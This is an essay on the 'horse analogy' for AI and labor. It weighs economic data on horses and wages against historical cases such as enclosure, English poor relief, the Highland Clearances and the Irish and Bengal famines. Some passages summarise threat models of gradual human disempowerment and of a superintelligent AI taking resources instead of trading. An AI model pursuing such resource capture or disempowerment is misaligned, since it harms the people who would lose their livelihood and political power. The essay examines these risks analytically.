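# The horse analogy and the history of how societies treated economically unnecessary people

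## What happened to working horses, and what AI writers infer from it

The horse analogy compares human workers in the age of artificial intelligence with the working horses that engines replaced in the first half of the twentieth century. For a long time, new machines raised the demand for horses. Then tractors and motor vehicles took over nearly every job a horse could do, at lower cost, and owners stopped paying to keep horses. Writers who use the analogy expect human labor to lose its value once AI systems and robots can do most work more cheaply than people. Some also infer that people would then fare as horses did.

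The argument depends on subsistence cost, the cost of keeping a worker, human or horse, alive and fit to work. People become economically unnecessary when their labor is worth less to the elite (those who control land, capital or the state) than the cost of supporting them.

### The decline of the working horse

In *A Farewell to Alms*, the economic historian Gregory Clark (2006) treats horses as a class of employee. The number of working horses in England peaked at 3.25 million in 1901, long after the Industrial Revolution. Railways had taken over long-distance haulage, but horses still plowed fields, pulled wagons and canal boats, and worked in mines. By 1924 the internal combustion engine had cut their number to less than two million. Clark observes that all these horses could have stayed in work at some wage, but that wage was too low to pay for their feed, let alone for breeding replacements.

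The phrase "peak horse" often accompanies the story but does not come from this passage. Clark wrote in his draft that the horse population was "maximized" in 1901, and the printed text, as quoted in the blog post *Will smarter computers replace humans?*, uses "peaked" instead. The economist Brad DeLong was using "peak horse" by 2015, in Equitable Growth's *Technological Progress Anxiety*, where he also asked what "peak human" would look like.

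Clark wanted to explain why machines had not displaced unskilled people as they had horses. In 1821 the economist David Ricardo built a model in which some kinds of machinery cause unemployment. Later economists replied that as long as firms can substitute between labor and capital, every type of labor adds something to output, so full employment is always possible at some wage. Clark accepted this but pointed out that the argument sets no minimum for that wage. In practice unskilled workers did very well. He credited their dexterity and their feel for other people's moods, which machines could not match, and an unexpected fall in birth rates, which kept workers scarce. He did not expect this to last forever. If computing power kept getting cheaper, he wrote, these abilities too might lose their value, and displaced workers would have to depend on "the charity of their fellow citizens".

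The comparison is older than Clark's book. Wassily Leontief (1983), in *The Long-Term Impact of Technology on Employment and Unemployment*, predicted that people would lose their place as the most important factor in production, just as horses had lost theirs on farms, where tractors eventually replaced them all. American unemployment had passed 10% the year before, but it then fell, and many economists regarded the analogy as another failed prediction.

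Predictions that machines would replace horses failed for most of a century. The railway cut the number of daily coaches between Liverpool and Manchester from twenty-nine in early 1830 to one by 1833. But trains also brought more goods and passengers to the stations, and horses carried them the last few miles. Brynjolfsson and McAfee recount in *Will Humans Go the Way of Horses?* (2015) that the number of horses and mules in the United States grew sixfold between 1840 and 1900. Economists call the assumption that there is a fixed amount of work the "lump of labor fallacy." Brynjolfsson and McAfee write that someone in 1900 could have used this growth to coin a "lump of equine labor fallacy," but would soon have been wrong.

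Writers quote the American figures inconsistently. Olmstead and Rhode's study of how the tractor spread, *Reshaping the Landscape* (2001), puts the peak at 26.7 million farm horses and mules in 1918. Csorba's report for the US Department of Agriculture, *The Use of Horses and Mules on Farms* (1959), gives counts for several later years.

| Year | Horses and mules on US farms | Below the 1918 peak | Source |
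|---|---|---|---|
| 1918 | 26.7 million | – | Olmstead and Rhode |
| 1930 | 19.1 million | 28% | Csorba |
| 1940 | 14.5 million | 46% | Csorba |
| 1950 | 7.8 million | 71% | Csorba |
| 1958 | 3.3 million | 87% | Csorba |
| 1960 | under 3 million | more than 88% | Olmstead and Rhode |

In *Horses*, a five-minute talk from the summer of 2025, Andy Jones said that 90% of American horses disappeared between 1930 and 1950. Farm counts show a fall of 59% over those two decades, and a fall of about 90% only over the longer period from 1918 to 1960. Two other estimates that people cite are much closer to the farm counts. They put the number of horses 70% below its peak by 1950 and 85% below it by 1960.

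The error matters because Jones's point is about speed. He was one of the first researchers at the AI company Anthropic, and in 2024 he and other long-serving staff were answering some 4,000 questions a month from new hires. Then Anthropic's model Claude became good enough to answer some of them, and six months later 80% of the questions he used to get had stopped coming. He argues that engines also improved steadily for two centuries while horses stayed in use, then overtook them suddenly. The horse counts show a forty-year decline instead, but farmers' new investment fits his argument better. Olmstead and Rhode calculate that from the mid-1920s, outside the worst of the Depression, horses made up only 15 to 30% of the new pulling power farmers invested in. Farmers shifted their investment away from horses quickly, although the horses already alive took decades to disappear.

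The number of working horses in the United States shrank mainly because breeders raised too few replacements. When the price of a grown horse fell permanently by 10% relative to the cost of rearing one, the proportion of colts fell by roughly 7 to 9%. By 1931 the Department of Agriculture was reporting that breeders produced only half the colts needed to keep numbers steady. The average age of a draft animal rose from about 9 years in 1923 to more than 12 in 1935. This is less grim than the usual account, such as Clark's, in which England's horses went to the knacker's yard. Of the 314,000 horses and mules that left American farms in 1940, federally inspected plants slaughtered about 19,000, or 6%. The share rose as demand for pet food grew, peaking at just under half in 1956. These are minimum figures, because some animals may have gone to uninspected plants.

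Some farmers also chose to keep horses they no longer needed, which Olmstead and Rhode attribute partly to affection. Csorba reports that in 1956 about 15% of the horses and mules on farms did no work or were used only for riding. By 1999 the number of horses and other equines in the country had recovered to 5.3 million, nearly all of them kept for recreation.

### Why comparative advantage did not save the horse

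The standard economic reply to the analogy is comparative advantage. A producer has a comparative advantage in a good if it gives up less of other goods to make it than anyone else would. Even a producer who is worse at making everything can have one. Joel Mokyr, Chris Vickers and Nicolas Ziebarth used this principle in 2015 to argue that most workers would still have useful tasks in a far more automated economy. DeLong replied in Equitable Growth by rewriting their sentence with "horses" in place of "workers" and dating it a century earlier.

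An example shows where the reply falls short. Suppose that in a day a horse can plow 1 acre or haul 5 ton-miles (a ton-mile is one ton carried one mile), while a tractor can plow 5 acres or haul 50 ton-miles. The tractor is better at both jobs. But in the time each takes to plow an acre, the horse could haul only 5 ton-miles and the tractor could haul 10, so the horse has the comparative advantage in plowing.

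A farmer with one horse and one tractor has 3 acres to plow and can sell any amount of hauling. Without the horse, the tractor plows for three-fifths of the day and hauls 20 ton-miles in the rest. If the horse plows one of the acres, the tractor finishes the other two in two-fifths of the day and hauls 30 ton-miles. The horse therefore adds 10 ton-miles by plowing, but would add only 5 by hauling. So the theory is right about which job the horse should do.

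A horse can have a comparative advantage in hauling and still not be worth keeping. If hauling pays 10 cents a ton-mile, a horse that brings in a dollar a day and costs 80 cents a day to keep earns the farmer 20 cents. At 5 cents a ton-mile, the same horse brings in 50 cents and the farmer loses 30 cents a day, even though its comparative advantage hasn't changed.

Tractors also push the price toward the second case. By plowing an acre, the horse saves one-fifth of a tractor's day. Once farmers can get as many tractors as they want, nobody will pay more to have a horse plow that acre than a fifth of what a tractor costs per day, so the horse's earnings fall as tractors get cheaper. The same ceiling would apply to a human wage in any job that a machine can do equally well.

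Lower living costs might rescue the worker, and for a while they helped the horse. In 1915 American horses and mules ate the crops of 93 million acres; by 1960 they needed only 5 million. As tractors freed this land, feed prices fell, and so did the price of horses. In real terms, a mature horse in 1925 cost less than half of what it had in 1915. Olmstead and Rhode find that this kept horses competitive for longer, especially in the South. But a horse also needs shelter and daily care, and it eats on days when it does no work, and eventually its value fell faster than the cost of keeping it.

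AI could lower the price of a far larger share of what people need than the tractor did of what horses needed, which is a real weakness in the analogy. But it could also raise some prices. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) warns that AI systems may outbid people for land, energy and raw materials. David Duvenaud, a computer scientist and one of the paper's co-authors, added in an interview with the careers organization 80,000 Hours that employing people is a nuisance in itself. Firms would not want 12-year-olds even at a dollar an hour, he said, and they may come to see all human workers as similarly slow and unreliable compared with AI.

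### How much human work would be left

The economist Brian Albrecht doubts that things would get that far. In *You are not a horse*, a May 2026 essay in the newsletter Economic Forces, he argues that horses basically had one job, whereas human labor goes into almost everything people buy. Demand for human labor would reach zero only if every product lost every trace of human work along its whole supply chain. When AI makes one thing cheaper, customers spend the savings on something else. In the past, they have spent those savings on services, where a larger share of each dollar goes to workers. Most American consumer spending went to physical goods in 1929, but about two-thirds now goes to services.

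Albrecht then considers an extreme case in which AI completely takes over 85% of the economy. The remaining 15% of spending goes to things like elder care, live performance, therapy and skilled trades, and at least 30% of that 15% pays for human labor. Labor's share of all spending is then at least 0.15 × 0.30, or 4.5%.

He calls this the lowest possible bound, but it depends on the 15% and the 30%, both of which he assumes. He takes seriously an objection from the economist Philip Trammell, who expects AI to keep inventing products that compete with human services. Original Coca-Cola once held half of the soda market, but its share fell below 20% as new drinks appeared, even though people still liked it. Albrecht replies that richer people have consistently wanted more services that involve humans. That is good evidence about the past century, but weaker evidence about a world in which machines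 can supply the services too. Falling to zero would also be a more extreme outcome than what happened to horses, since American farms still had nearly 3 million horses and mules in 1960.

Even if the bound holds, we can infer little from it about what any one person would earn. Kulveit and colleagues cite a figure of about 60% for labor's current share of American output. If that share fell to 4.5%, output would have to grow more than thirteenfold for workers as a group to earn what they earn today. Albrecht is right that workers' total pay can rise while their share shrinks, if the economy grows fast enough. But a few sought-after surgeons and performers could receive most of that pay, while millions of others earned less than their subsistence cost.

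People could keep 4.5% of spending and still have no bargaining power, if the elite could do without everything they supply. Everyone notices within days when dockers or power workers strike, but the farms, the factories and the police would keep running through a strike by musicians and therapists.

### From worthless labor to abandoned people

Even if most human labor loses its value, it does not follow that nobody would support the people who used to sell it. The first claim is about economics and the second is about politics. The two are easy to confuse in the case of horses because the farmer who judged that a horse was no longer profitable also decided whether to feed it, whereas human workers have some say in whether they are supported.

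Brynjolfsson and McAfee list three ways in which people differ from horses. People can own capital, so they can live on income from the machines that replace them. They can also vote, and they can revolt, whereas horses, the two remark, did not protest. Their best example combines ownership and voting. Alaska pays part of its oil revenue into a fund that sends nearly every resident a yearly dividend, $1,884 in 2014, and Alaskans created the fund by a two-to-one vote. Brynjolfsson and McAfee concede that ownership is the weak point, quoting the economist Thomas Piketty's finding that the poorer half of every known society has owned almost nothing, generally little more than 5% of total wealth.

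Duvenaud thinks all three protections depend on a fourth, which is being needed. In his account, Western states have treated their people well for two or three centuries because they needed them, and because freedom and private property were the best way to achieve growth. "Life can only get so bad when you're needed," he told 80,000 Hours. In an example he borrows from the political scientist Allan Dafoe, Prussia began to educate its common people in the 1700s because armies with muskets had become stronger than armies of knights and poorly armed peasants, and musket armies needed educated men. The elite disliked the change but accepted it because of military competition. Duvenaud suggests that competition could also reverse such gains.

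*Gradual Disempowerment* makes the same argument in general terms. People keep economies and states serving their interests partly through deliberate acts, such as voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because these systems cannot run without them. A government needs taxpayers, soldiers, officials and a public that mostly obeys the law without being forced to. Even a dictator needs guards, who can refuse orders. If AI systems generate the revenue and staff the security forces, a government can ignore its citizens and lose little, much as some oil states already can. Elections might then continue but have less influence, and protests would be easier to predict and stop. This could happen without any AI system rebelling, because firms and governments that rely on machines would outcompete those that insist on people.

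Property looks like a stronger protection, and Duvenaud is less sure of his argument here. The economist Robin Hanson likens people in such an economy to retirees, who live on what they own without working. Duvenaud's counterexample is the English aristocracy, which held the land and the political connections when industry arrived and still missed most of the new wealth. This shows how owners can fall behind, but not how they would become destitute, and he admits that he has no "slam-dunk story" for how people would lose even a small income from their property. His interviewer, Rob Wiblin, also doubted that Britain would cancel elections just because its people had stopped working, since the British have habits and preferences about how they are governed. Duvenaud agreed that any such change would be gradual.

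Wiblin's doubt points to something that neither side puts on its list. People sometimes support others who are of no use to them because they believe they should, and Clark's "charity" is one name for it. With that belief added, there are five protections that might keep economically unnecessary people alive and decently treated:

- **Usefulness.** The elite needs their work, taxes or military service, or expects to need them later.
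- **Property.** They own land or capital, or hold rights of use that courts will enforce against stronger parties.
- **Votes.** They can remove the people who decide on their support.
- **The threat of revolt.** They can do enough damage that supporting them is cheaper than fighting them.
- **Moral norms.** Those with power share a belief that people are owed support or protection whatever they produce.

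If Duvenaud is right, the last four should give way once the first has gone. History offers only a partial test of this, because although groups have often become useless to an elite, the elite has always needed other people, if only to farm and fight. Those people may have been related to members of the unneeded groups or sympathized with them.

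## Enclosures, poor relief and the Highland Clearances

Comparative advantage gives a stronger party a reason to trade with a weaker one, but only while the stronger party gains more by trading than by taking what the weaker one has. *The Problem* (2025), an introduction to AI risk by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, uses this point to argue against the hope that a superintelligent AI would keep people around as trading partners. Two commenters on LessWrong, the web forum where the essay was posted, argued over a historical case in which the stronger party was human.

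The first commenter expected AI-driven firms to take most people's property by means that are already legal, such as lobbying, small print and rewritten laws. The commenter cited English enclosure as a precedent. Enclosure turned open fields and commons, which people had shared rights to use, into exclusive private property, and the commenter believed the elite had deliberately impoverished most of the country to enrich itself. The second commenter replied that the main wave of enclosure acts, from about 1760 to 1830, came just before a large and lasting rise in living standards for every class.

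Both commenters could be right, because the first was asking what happened to the people who lost their land and the second was asking what happened to later generations. The second accepted that many people became worse off, but thought that the winners outnumbered them. The first answered that AI could also produce more winners than losers, if the winners were a trillion AIs and a handful of humans. Whether anyone protected the villagers who lost out doesn't depend on what their great-grandchildren earned.

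### What villagers lost to enclosure

The historian Leigh Shaw-Taylor describes common land in *Who had access to common land?* (2025) as land that several people could use for set purposes, mostly grazing, without owning or renting it. Farmers grew crops on private strips in the open fields, but after the harvest anyone with common rights could put animals on the stubble. They could also graze the hay meadows after mowing and use the permanent rough pasture, known as the waste, which in some places supplied peat or gorse for fuel. A household had common rights if it held land in the open fields or lived in a house that carried common rights. Such a cottage usually gave its occupier grazing for two cows and perhaps six to ten sheep.

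In the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, most enclosure required an act of Parliament, and landowners petitioned for one covering their own parish. Opponents could petition against it, but Parliament weighed the two sides mainly by how much land each held, so a few large owners could outweigh a village of cottagers. The act ended common rights and redivided the land. Anyone who owned field land or common rights received a plot in exchange. A laborer who rented a cottage with grazing rights had no claim to a plot, because the compensation went to the landlord.

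Historians disagree about how many laborers had common rights to lose. According to Shaw-Taylor, 53 houses in Weston Turville, Buckinghamshire, had common rights in 1798. Laborers made up 64% of the village's men but owned only 2 to 3% of these houses and rented 13 to 18% of them. Farmers rented 69%, and some held as many as five. After similar studies elsewhere, he concludes that 85% of farm laborers had no access to common land by the end of the century. In *Parliamentary Enclosure and the Emergence of an English Agricultural Proletariat* (2001), an earlier study of ten settlements, he had already rejected the view that enclosure made most laborers dependent on wages, since they were dependent on wages before enclosure.

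Gregory Clark, who counted England's working horses, and Anthony Clark reached a similar view in *Common Rights to Land in England, 1475–1839* (2001), using land owned by charities as a sample of the whole country. They estimate that 27% of land was common in 1600, and that most of it was already closed to people without formal rights. Waste that the landless poor could use made up 4% of the land, and most of it was low quality. Shaw-Taylor thinks that perhaps half of England and Wales was common in 1500, while the Clarks tentatively put England's share at a third. They agree that few of the poor had a legal share in it.

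In *Enclosures, Common Rights, and Women* (1990), Jane Humphries valued common rights and their products at market prices and argued that they mattered a good deal to working people. Women and children used the commons most, so enclosure left whole families more dependent on wages, and women more dependent on whoever earned them. Her argument is partly compatible with the counts of legal rights, because a list of people entitled to graze cows could omit a child who gathered fuel where neighbors tolerated it. But if the open waste was as small as the Clarks estimate, the gains from such gathering can't have been large for most laborers nationally.

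Commoners who did have rights could end up worse off even when they received land. *'The Bull is Half the Herd'*, a study of enclosures between 1750 and 1850, finds that the plots they received were too small to leave them as well off as before.

Property therefore protected people according to how much of it they had and how well the law recognized it. Large owners ended up with land they could use as they liked. A cottager with a legal right might get a plot too small to support a cow, and a family that had used the common by custom might get nothing. This history matters for the hope that people could live on what they own once their labor is worthless, because a legislature that enforces property rights can also redefine them. The legislators who did so in this case came largely from the class that stood to gain.

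### Why parishes paid the poor

Villagers without land could also turn to poor relief. Acts of Parliament in 1597–98 and 1601 required every parish in England to support its poor from a tax on local property. Parish overseers had to find work for the able-bodied, apprentice poor children to a trade and give money to the old and infirm. According to the economic historian George Boyer, these laws responded to a crisis in which real wages had fallen by about 60% over the sixteenth century and four bad harvests in a row had brought famine conditions. Henry VIII had also closed the monasteries, which used to give alms. Boyer thinks Parliament wanted both to prevent starvation and to keep order, so moral norms and the threat of revolt both shaped poor relief from the start.

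Poor relief began small, grew for more than a century and later fell. Boyer's figures show this trend using Peter Lindert's estimates of relief as a share of the economy.

| Year | Relief as a share of GDP | Real relief per head of population (1803 = 100) |
|---|---|---|
| 1748–50 | 0.99% | 46 |
| 1776 | 1.59% | 64 |
| 1803 | 2.15% | 100 |
| 1821 | 2.66% | 114 |
| 1831 | 2.00% | 108 |
| 1841 | 1.12% | 62 |
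| 1861 | 0.86% | 60 |
| 1881 | 0.70% | 69 |

From 1795 to 1834 England spent a much larger share of its income on the poor than the rest of western Europe did. Boyer attributes much of this spending to the interests of grain farmers rather than to a strong sense of duty. Farmers needed many workers at harvest and few in winter, but they had to keep those workers from leaving for other farms or the towns between harvests. They could hire men by the year, pay harvest wages high enough to last until spring, or lay men off in winter and let the parish support them through poor relief.

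Suppose a laborer's family needs £30 a year to stay in the village. If the farmers hire him all year, they pay the whole £30. If they hire him only in the busy months, they might pay £20 in wages while the parish pays £10 in relief. Farmers who hire labor pay, say, 60% of the parish's poor tax, so they contribute £6 of the relief, and shopkeepers, artisans and small farmers who hire nobody contribute the other £4. The farmers' total cost falls to £26, and the laborer's income stays the same.

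Employers could arrange this because they controlled the parish votes that shaped relief, while the people who received it had almost no say. Laws of 1782 and 1818 gave more votes to people with more property, and Boyer notes in an essay for Econlib that a large landholder could cast up to six.

Relief was highest in the grain-growing south and east. In 1802–03, 23% of people in Sussex received it, against 7% in Lancashire. But the south was also poorer. Farm laborers' real wages in fifteen southern grain counties fell by about 19% between 1767–70 and 1795, and women and children were losing their income from spinning. Grain farming alone does not explain the regional differences. Durham, where people had more work outside farming, had a larger share of its land under the plow than Sussex but spent less than a third as much per head on relief. The historian Steven King attributes the differences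 to separate local cultures of welfare, among the poor as well as the officials. Boyer claims only that some of the increase in relief was a subsidy to farmers, and the evidence supports that claim well.

Even if his explanation is entirely right, it covers only people whom farmers expected to need again, not the old and infirm, whom parishes had supported long before the subsidy began. By the late seventeenth century, in many parishes, most people who drew a regular weekly pension were 60 or older, and women outnumbered men by as much as three to one. Real relief spending per head rose by 84% between 1696 and 1748–50, largely because parishes paid the old more.

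Boyer's county figures allow a rough test of whether farmers' need for labor drove all relief. If it did, grain counties should have supported more of their old and disabled people too. The estimates below, for 1802–03, are the share of the population on relief multiplied by the share of recipients who were over 60 or disabled.

| County | Population on relief | Recipients over 60 or disabled | Old or disabled recipients as a share of the population |
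|---|---|---|---|
| Sussex | 22.6% | 8.7% | 2.0% |
| Berkshire | 20.0% | 12.7% | 2.5% |
| Devon | 12.3% | 23.1% | 2.8% |
| Lancashire | 6.7% | 15.0% | 1.0% |
| Cornwall | 6.6% | 31.0% | 2.0% |
| England and Wales | 11.4% | 16.0% | 1.8% |

The share of people on relief was more than three times as large in Sussex as in Cornwall, but the two counties supported the same share of old and disabled people. Nearly all the extra recipients in Sussex were people who could work. The figures include the number of recipients but not the amount each received, so they can't show that parishes were equally generous. They do suggest that parishes supported people who could no longer work on a different principle from the one behind winter payments to laborers.

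Moral norms are the best candidate for that principle. A bedridden widow of seventy had no vote, rarely owned property, and posed no threat of revolt. Self-interest could still have played some part. Younger laborers may have been more willing to stay in a parish that would keep them in old age, and taxpayers with aging parents saved money when the parish supported them. These motives could extend to old people who were no longer useful, but only because of their ties to people who were.

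The duty also stopped at the parish boundary. Under the Settlement Act of 1662, everyone belonged to one parish, and other parishes could remove newcomers who seemed "likely to be chargeable", meaning likely to need relief. Parishes used this power selectively against single women, older workers and men with large families. Officials who paid pensions to their own parish's old people tried to keep out those from elsewhere. In 1795 Parliament limited removal to people who had asked for relief.

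### What changed in 1834

The cost of relief provoked opposition. Thomas Malthus argued that relief encouraged the poor to have children they could not feed, and proposed that no child born after a certain date should qualify for it. David Ricardo, whose model had shown how machinery might cause unemployment, also wanted to phase relief out, so that the poor would learn to rely on their own efforts. In 1830–31 farm laborers rose up across southern England in the Captain Swing riots, and in 1832 a frightened government appointed a commission on the Poor Laws.

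Nassau Senior and Edwin Chadwick wrote in the commission's report that relief let farmers and other employers dismiss and rehire men as they pleased and pass part of the wage bill to others. They also claimed that in many parishes relief had made laborers less productive and cut rents by half or more, which gave landowners a reason to side against their own tenant farmers. They proposed a rule of "less eligibility", under which life on relief should be worse than the life of the poorest independent laborer. To ensure this, able-bodied people and their families would get help only inside a workhouse.

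Senior and Chadwick wrote that refusing relief to people who could not find a living by work was "repugnant to the common sentiments of mankind". Malthus and Ricardo had argued for ending relief altogether. The commission shared much of their economics but still held that every civilized society owed its poor a bare minimum of relief.

The Poor Law Amendment Act of 1834 grouped parishes into unions under central supervision, which weakened the farmers who had run relief locally. Real spending on relief per head fell by 43% between 1831 and 1841. The people who depended on relief had no vote to use against the Act. The Reform Act of 1832 had given more men the vote, but it kept a property qualification that excluded farm laborers, and no women could vote.

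The Swing riots helped bring about a harsher law, but when the commissioners tried to set up poor law unions in the industrial north in 1837, opposition was so strong that several cities delayed the new system. Elsewhere, taxpayers often balked because a workhouse place cost more than helping people at home. Historians still dispute how far the able-bodied lost outdoor relief (relief outside the workhouse) in practice. The historian Lynn Hollen Lees estimates that about a tenth of the population still received some kind of relief each year between 1850 and 1870.

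The old were less secure than the wording of the 1834 Poor Law reforms implied. In the 1870s local officials cut outdoor relief for every kind of pauper, including those whom the reformers had been willing to help at home. No new law required these cuts. The central board and a private body, the Charity Organization Society, had persuaded the officials that easy relief destroyed self-reliance, and cutting it also lowered taxes. The number of people on outdoor relief fell by a third between 1871 and 1876. By 1900 many of the poor saw relief as shameful. In York that year 3,451 people received it, fewer than half the 7,230 whom the social researcher Seebohm Rowntree counted in severe poverty. State pensions for the old followed in 1908.

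This episode weakens the case for relying on moral norms alone. Officials in the 1870s could withhold money from the poor while still believing that they owed them something, as long as they accepted the theory that withholding it was good for the poor. The theory was easier to accept because following it cost little.

### The Highlands after kelp

Enclosure is only a partial test of the horse analogy, because most of the villagers it displaced were still wanted as workers. J. D. Chambers argued in 1953 that enclosure caused no real flight from the countryside. *Parliamentary Enclosure and Uprooted Labor* disputes his claim that enclosed villages grew faster than villages that still had common land. But those who left could find work elsewhere. In the north and midlands, farm laborers' real wages were about 50% higher in the 1820s than in 1770, and the textile mills of Lancashire and Yorkshire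 were hiring women and children.

The Scottish Highlands come closer to a case in which the work itself lost its value. As the story is usually told, landlords on the west coast and the islands made large profits from kelp, seaweed that their tenants gathered and burned to make alkali for glass and soap. The work needed many workers, so landlords wanted to keep their tenants from emigrating. They backed the Passenger Vessels Act of 1803, which raised fares by setting minimum standards for space and food on emigrant ships. After the Napoleonic Wars, cheaper sources of alkali caused the price of kelp to collapse, and landlords had more tenants than they could use. Many landlords evicted tenants, often to make room for sheep, and some paid for their passage overseas.

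Most of these tenants had no vote and few legal rights to their land, so their protection had depended largely on their usefulness. But supporters of the 1803 act could have humane reasons as well as selfish ones, because emigrants did suffer on overcrowded ships. Landlords had also begun clearing inland glens for sheep while kelp was still profitable on the coast, so tenants could lose their homes simply because another use of the land paid more. Historians disagree about how much to blame the landlords and how much to blame a growing population on poor soil, especially once the potato blight that caused the Irish famine reached the Highlands in the 1840s. The order of events fits Duvenaud's view that people are safe while they are needed, but records of individual estates would be needed to show how often the loss of kelp was the deciding reason for clearing tenants.

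A landlord who paid a family's fare to Canada was getting rid of people he didn't want to support, but sending them where their labor still had value. That made eviction cheaper for him and made the family less likely to die as a result. If machines could do people's work more cheaply everywhere, emigration would no longer offer that escape.

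## Famines: who was fed and who was not

A family evicted from a Highland glen could look for work in Glasgow or Canada, but famine victims die unless someone who controls food acts within weeks or months. Some writers on AI therefore use famines as evidence of how elites treat people they don't need. The blogger daveshap, in *You're not ready for how AI will refactor society*, writes that the British Empire let millions of Bengalis starve because it wanted the food for other purposes. He concludes that nobody should bet on "the goodwill of power" once machines do all the work. His inference holds only if nobody needed the people who starved.

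### Starving beside food for sale

In 1976 and 1977, the economist Amartya Sen caused a stir by challenging the common belief that famines happen because there is too little food, according to Osmani's *The Entitlement Approach to Famine*. Sen asked how much food each person could lawfully get by growing it, buying it, earning it or being given it, and called this the person's entitlement. People starve when their entitlement no longer covers what they need to eat, which can happen even when the shops are full of food.

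Suppose a farm laborer earns 9 rupees a month and his family needs 60 kilograms of rice. At 10 rupees per 100 kilograms, the rice costs him 6 rupees and he has 3 left for everything else. If the price triples and his wage stays the same, his 9 rupees buy only 30 kilograms, half of what the family needs. A sharecropper who receives 70 kilograms a month from the crop instead of a wage eats as well as before. *Poverty and Famines*, a review of Sen's 1981 book in the London Review of Books, puts fishermen and barbers in the same position as the laborer, because they too must trade for their food.

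Horses became unprofitable because their work lost value. In a famine, a laborer's work is as useful as it was a month earlier, but his subsistence now costs more than his wage. He may be economically unnecessary until the next harvest lowers food prices, and then be needed again.

### Ireland's "redundant" people

Potato blight reached Ireland in 1845. Dash (2014), in *Queen Victoria’s £5*, puts the deaths at a million or more, about one person in eight. Within six years more than a quarter of the population had died or emigrated, according to the Journal of Liberal History's *The 1847 Financial Crisis and the Irish Famine* (2024).

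British writers had long called Ireland's population "redundant", meaning that the country had more laborers than its farms and employers could support with paid work. That judgment reflected how owners were using the land. History Ireland's *The triumph of dogma ideology and famine relief* describes a school of economic thought that expected Ireland to support several times its population, provided that landowners employed the poor or gave way to investors who would.

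For a time the British state fed people on a very large scale. Professor Kennedy said in Newstalk's *Compensation for the Famine doesn't make sense* that it employed three quarters of a million people on public works and was feeding three million at soup kitchens in July 1847. But the government had already decided to move the cost to Ireland's poor law unions, the districts that paid for relief through a local tax called the poor rate. Two rules then gave landlords a reason to evict.

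Johnston's *Effects of the Famine 1* explains that one rule made the landlord pay all of the tax on any holding valued at under £4, which included most holdings in the western province of Connaught. The other rule was the Gregory clause of June 1847, named after the MP who proposed it. It barred poor law officials from giving relief to anyone who occupied more than a quarter of an acre.

A tenant might hold three acres valued at £3. When his potatoes fail, he has nothing to eat and can't pay his rent. The landlord still owes the poor rate on the holding, perhaps 5 shillings in the pound, or 15 shillings a year, and the rate rises as more people nearby go hungry. To get relief, the tenant must give up his land. The clause obliged the landlord to accept a surrender only if it covered the entire holding, so he could insist on getting the cabin too. He then pulls the cabin down and adds the three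 acres to a larger farm, whose tenant can pay rent and share the tax. The family still needs relief, but now every ratepayer in the union helps to pay for it. Irish landlords could therefore use poor relief to remove poor tenants, whereas English farmers had used it to keep laborers nearby until the harvest.

MPs knew about this when they debated repealing the clause on March 9, 1848. In the debate, recorded in Hansard's *House Of Commons*, one critic argued that landlords now stood to gain from their tenants' poverty and were refusing to employ them in order to recover the land. He reported 6,000 eviction notices in one month in the Kilrush union. Ministers replied that the clause required tenants to give up only land, so a landlord who leveled a house did so under his own powers. They added that the Poor Law Commissioners allowed relief to anyone who had really left his land, even if the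 landlord refused to take it back. They also said that before the clause, people with ten, twenty or thirty acres had been living on relief while their fields lay uncultivated.

Only nine members had opposed the clause in 1847. One Irish MP said he would have joined them, but he had gone home because of the famine. The smallholders had little say, because in 1829 Parliament had raised the property qualification for county voters in Ireland from 40 shillings to £10.

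Estimates of what the Treasury spent on relief range from £7 million to £10 million. The blog post *Guns versus butter* (2011) takes the £7 million figure from the historian Peter Gray, who calculates that it was less than half of one percent of Britain's national product over five years. Bates (2013) gives £8 million, much of it in advances that the government expected Ireland to repay, and compares this with the £69 million that Britain spent on the Crimean War of 1854–56. In the 1830s Parliament had also granted £20 million to compensate slave owners. *Ireland and the ‘£20 million swindle’*, in History Ireland, describes the awards to Irish owners.

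Historians disagree about why Britain did not spend more. Many blame a belief in free markets and self-reliance. The Journal of Liberal History stresses that a financial crisis in 1847 severely limited the government's options. A writer in the Catholic Herald calls the outcome genocide and points out that Lord Palmerston and other cabinet ministers owned large Irish estates.

The soup kitchens are hard to reconcile with a plan to kill the Irish, since a government with that aim would not have fed three million of them. They also show that the state could organize mass feeding when it chose to. The financial crisis helps explain the cuts of 1847, but the panic was over by the end of that year and people kept dying for several more years. Ideology is therefore the best explanation for most of the neglect, and landlords' interests made it worse. Ireland is among the closest cases so far to that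 of the horse, because many landlords stood to gain if the people on their land disappeared.

### Bengal's priority classes

In March 1942 Japanese forces took Rangoon and cut off Bengal's imports of Burmese rice. Fearing an invasion, British officials removed rice from coastal districts and seized or destroyed boats, which ruined many fishermen and boatmen. In October a cyclone struck the west of the province, and crop disease followed. By 1943 rice cost five to six times as much as in early 1942.

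The government set up the Famine Inquiry Commission in 1944. Its *Report on Bengal* found that only the poorer classes in the countryside had starved. Factory workers in Calcutta did not go short, because the government and employers had arranged to feed them. In August 1942 the Bengal government ranked food for the city's industrial area as "a very high priority" among its wartime duties. Employers opened grain shops that sold food to their workers at August 1942 prices, and paid the difference. The main scheme covered 620,000 workers by December, and other employers, including the railways, the port and the government, later provided for about 470,000 more.

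Calcutta produced more than half of India's war-related output (Ó Gráda 2010, *‘Sufficiency and Sufficiency and Sufficiency’*). In late December 1942 the authorities seized rice from mills and warehouses around the city to supply its workers, whom officials called the "priority classes". Besides being useful, the workers benefited from officials' fear of unrest. Dockyards, engineering firms and utilities, which had promised to feed workers' families too, received 7 seers of rice a week for each worker (about 14 pounds), while other firms received 5. The Famine Inquiry Commission records that officials did not want to cut the larger ration in case it disturbed "industrial peace".

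Nobody made such arrangements for the villages, where about 10 million people lived mainly on farm wages. As prices rose, they sold their tools, their clothes and even the doors and windows of their houses. Those who already depended on charity starved first. Neighbors had treated giving them rice as a moral duty in ordinary years, when it took little sacrifice, but stopped when rice became scarce and expensive.

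The Famine Inquiry Commission estimated that 1.5 million people died. It rejected an estimate of 3.5 million by the anthropologist K. P. Chattopadhyaya, who had extrapolated from surveys of the worst-hit areas. Most later estimates are higher than the commission's. Osmani gives two to three million, and the World Peace Foundation's *Famine in the Dark* (2025), a comparison of famines with press freedom, gives three million.

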